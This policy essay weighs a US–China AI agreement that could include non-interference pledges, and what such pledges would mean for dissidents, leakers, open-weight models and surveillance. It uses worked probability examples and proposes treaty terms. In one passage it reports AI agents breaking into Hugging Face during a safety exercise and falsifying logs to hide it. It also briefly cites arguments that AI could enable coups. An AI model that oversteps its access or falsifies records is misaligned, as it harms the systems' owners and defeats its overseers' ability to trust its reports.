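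Defining interference by method has its own drawbacks. A ban on hidden state sponsorship would have outlawed the CIA's secret programme in Poland but allowed the open grants from the National Endowment for Democracy. It would also let governments use true facts selectively. That is a real weakness, but any rule strict enough to prevent it would forbid most political speech. A sensible clause would add that answering a question is never interference.

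The main American companies do not offer their chatbots in China, so users there have to disguise their location to reach them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue that the talks should leave out access to American models, export controls and open-source software policy, to keep the talks small and technical. Their advice would also protect dissidents, because a company's commercial decision to stay out of a market can change next year, while a treaty duty to stay out is much harder to undo.

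A ban on leaks could damage the rest of an AI agreement. Much of the evidence about the camps in Xinjiang came from leaked official files, and AI makes such files far more useful because it can translate and cross-check thousands of pages overnight. But a leaker is also the person most likely to reveal that a laboratory is secretly breaking limits on AI training. If each power promised to ignore or return leakers, both would lose one of their best ways of catching the other cheating.

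The 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol bar both countries from returning refugees to a place where they would face persecution. But they do not oblige a government to issue visas, so a secret promise to refuse them to a rival's AI researchers or dissidents might be legal, and it would be hard to detect. The agreement could also help exiles if each power promised not to use AI to track down and threaten its opponents on the other's soil.

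### Whether AI monitoring would stop third parties

Help for people in a rival's sphere has often come from third parties, such as Yugoslavia in Greece, American unions in Poland and Congress over Hong Kong. AI monitoring could make such help easier to detect, but secrecy was seldom what allowed it in these cases. The unions announced their aid fund to reporters, and Congress votes in public. To stop them, the US government would have had to punish its own citizens or legislators.

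Monitoring matters more in the country that receives foreign support than in the countries that send it. Suppose the police in a dependent country catch a courier on 5 per cent of trips. The courier then has a 36 per cent chance of completing twenty trips. If software that compares faces, phone locations and travel records raises the risk to 50 per cent a trip, that chance falls to about one in a million. Donors abroad would be as free to send support as before, but almost none of it would arrive. The dominant power can do this without an agreement with its rival.

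Dependence could restrain allied states more effectively than surveillance. Middle powers such as Britain and France, which are influential but far weaker than the United States or China, rely on American chips and cloud services. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If Washington promised Beijing to restrain its allies, it could threaten to cut off the computing power their AI services run on. Stalin had a similar hold over Bulgaria, which asked his permission before arming the Greeks.

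British plans for an international agreement on AI show this dependence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to adopt common standards in November 2027, while Britain chairs it. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, he will need American and Chinese approval, and Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. But Britain needed nobody's approval to admit people from Hong Kong. Middle powers can still offer asylum, broadcasts and money under almost any agreement between the two leaders. They are least able to offer access to the best AI models, because they do not make them.

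Firms are a weaker version of the old unions. They have far more money, but they can lose markets and licences, and some depend on government contracts. They may also break an agreement without meaning to. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If agents like these copied files from a Chinese ministry and posted them online, Beijing would reasonably suspect American intelligence. The new incident channel might help in such a case, as long as nobody extended it to political speech.

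Open-weight models are the hardest kind of help to take back. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the models and run them without an internet connection. A dissident could use one to translate foreign news or draft a leaflet, and neither power could recall it. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, which train them to avoid subjects the Communist Party censors, but others can alter them. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on those subjects.

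An old copy of an open-weight model would lag behind the systems the police use, though, and no model can pay a fine or hide a family. The two powers could also ban new open-weight releases for safety reasons, because terrorists can download them too. That would be a legitimate reason, but the ban would still remove one of the few kinds of outside help that need no continuing support from abroad.

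Congress may be more willing to defy Trump now that his party has lost seats in the midterm elections of November 2026. A treaty approved by the Senate would carry more weight than a president's promise, but Congress could still override it in American law by passing a later statute. Congress would lose this power only if presidents no longer needed legislators. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make this possible by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers now need. If Americans lost their democracy in this way, people in the other power's sphere would lose an advocate.

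### How much outside support is worth

An invented example compares the effect of losing outside support with the effect of stronger control at home. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of political opening in any decade if people abroad support its dissidents, and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. Over five decades, the chance that it opens at least once is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) with support and 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵) without. If AI surveillance and policing cut the chances per decade to 4 and 2 per cent, the five-decade chances fall to 18 per cent (1 − 0.96⁵) and 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵).

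| | With outside support | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary control** | 67% | 41% |
| **Stronger control** | 18% | 10% |

Ending outside support lowers the figure by 26 percentage points under ordinary control and by only about 9 under stronger control. Stronger control lowers it by 49 points when support continues, so on these numbers it has nearly twice the effect of ending support. A country with stronger control and no outside support, at 10 per cent, would gain about 9 points if support resumed and 31 if control returned to ordinary levels. Outsiders who had to choose would therefore do more good by keeping surveillance technology away from the police than by protecting grants.

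By the same numbers, outside support halves the average wait for an opening, from 100 years to 50 under ordinary control and from 500 to 250 under stronger control. The harsher the control, the more years support saves. For anyone worried about lock-in, the wait may be the better measure.

This result depends on support doubling whatever chance there was. That is plausible if support works through local activists, as Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's research on nonviolent campaigns suggests, because foreigners can do little where the police have left no activists to help. But support might also act directly, such as through trade sanctions that split the ruling party. If it added a fixed 10 points to the rate per decade, the rates under stronger control would be 12 per cent with support and 2 per cent without, giving chances of 47 and 10 per cent over five decades. Support would then matter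 more under stronger control than under ordinary control. In the extreme case of lock-in, when nothing inside the country can change the regime, change could come only through outside support.

The example also assumes that decades are independent and rates are constant, which is not true of real countries. Communist rule lasted four decades in most of Eastern Europe, then collapsed in six countries within months because a change in Moscow affected them all.

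### The case for a deal and the case against

An agreement might prevent a war, because a government that thinks its rival's AI is about to turn its citizens against it may strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar danger over AI projects. Applying it to propaganda extends the paper's argument, but Soviet leaders in 1956 and 1968 did treat popular movements in their sphere as a security threat. An agreement might also protect ordinary people, including those in the spheres, from foreign systems designed to deceive them. Small states would benefit most from this protection because they have the weakest defences.

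The argument about war is weaker than it seems, because each side already has strong reasons of its own to avoid AI accidents and to keep machines from starting wars. Neither should need to stay silent about prisoners to get the other's cooperation. Sheehan warns Washington against relaxing chip export controls in return for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks that safety work done as a concession will be half-hearted. The same would be true of safety work that Beijing did in exchange for American silence.

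A broad pledge would also bind the two sides unequally. Beijing can silence its own companies and newspapers, while Washington can promise only what the constitution allows, as Roosevelt admitted in 1933. Beijing could complain of a breach whenever an American newspaper or union criticised China, and over time American officials might press the critics to stop to avoid these complaints. Dissidents in China would then lose support, even if the agreement did not forbid any help they needed.

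AI could also make a bad agreement last longer, because automatic monitoring would speed up the retaliation on which the two-power model depends. If both powers also reduced unrest in their own spheres so far that foreign support for it did them no harm, neither would have to fear retaliation for offering such support, but by then the support would be close to useless.

A narrow ban on deception therefore seems worth having, with or without a wider settlement, but a general promise to stay out of each other's internal affairs seems worth making only if there is good evidence that the promise itself would prevent a war.

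### Terms that would limit the damage

If the two powers wanted a broader agreement, its terms could reduce the harm. The obvious model is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, with its human rights principle and review meetings. An AI agreement could add a duty that the Helsinki states accepted only in 1989, to answer another state's questions about a particular case. The duty could cover people whom an AI system had identified for the police, and require the government to say what evidence a human had checked.

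Expiry dates would limit the harm of a non-interference promise most for the least effort. In the example above, under ordinary control, the chance of an opening after five decades is 67 per cent with continuous support. A ten-year promise to withhold support, after which support resumes, lowers that to 63 per cent, and a permanent promise lowers it to 41 per cent. The promise should lapse unless both sides renew it, because governments tend to extend whatever is easiest to extend. Even a short promise could do great harm if an uprising happened while it was in force.

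Each side also needs a right to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice, and the 1972 treaty on missile defence required six. An army can carry out a massacre in a week, so neither notice period would let the other power respond in time. An agreement could suspend the promise not to interfere as soon as a government used lethal force against large crowds, though the two powers would argue over whether that had happened.

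The agreement should also bind only the governments that sign it. It should not require them to police newspapers, unions, allies or legislatures, and it should not mention asylum. Both governments should publish the full text, so that dissidents do not wait in vain for help as the Greek Communists did. Officials who can be voted out or replaced should decide whether either side has broken the agreement. If AI systems made and enforced that decision, as the common successor does in the first ending of *AI 2027*, people might be unable to use a right to leave.

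Beijing would dislike most of these terms, as Moscow disliked many of the Final Act's, and would probably accept them only in return for something it wanted. China wants advanced American chips, but in November 2026 Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell it only older ones and would be content to sell it none.
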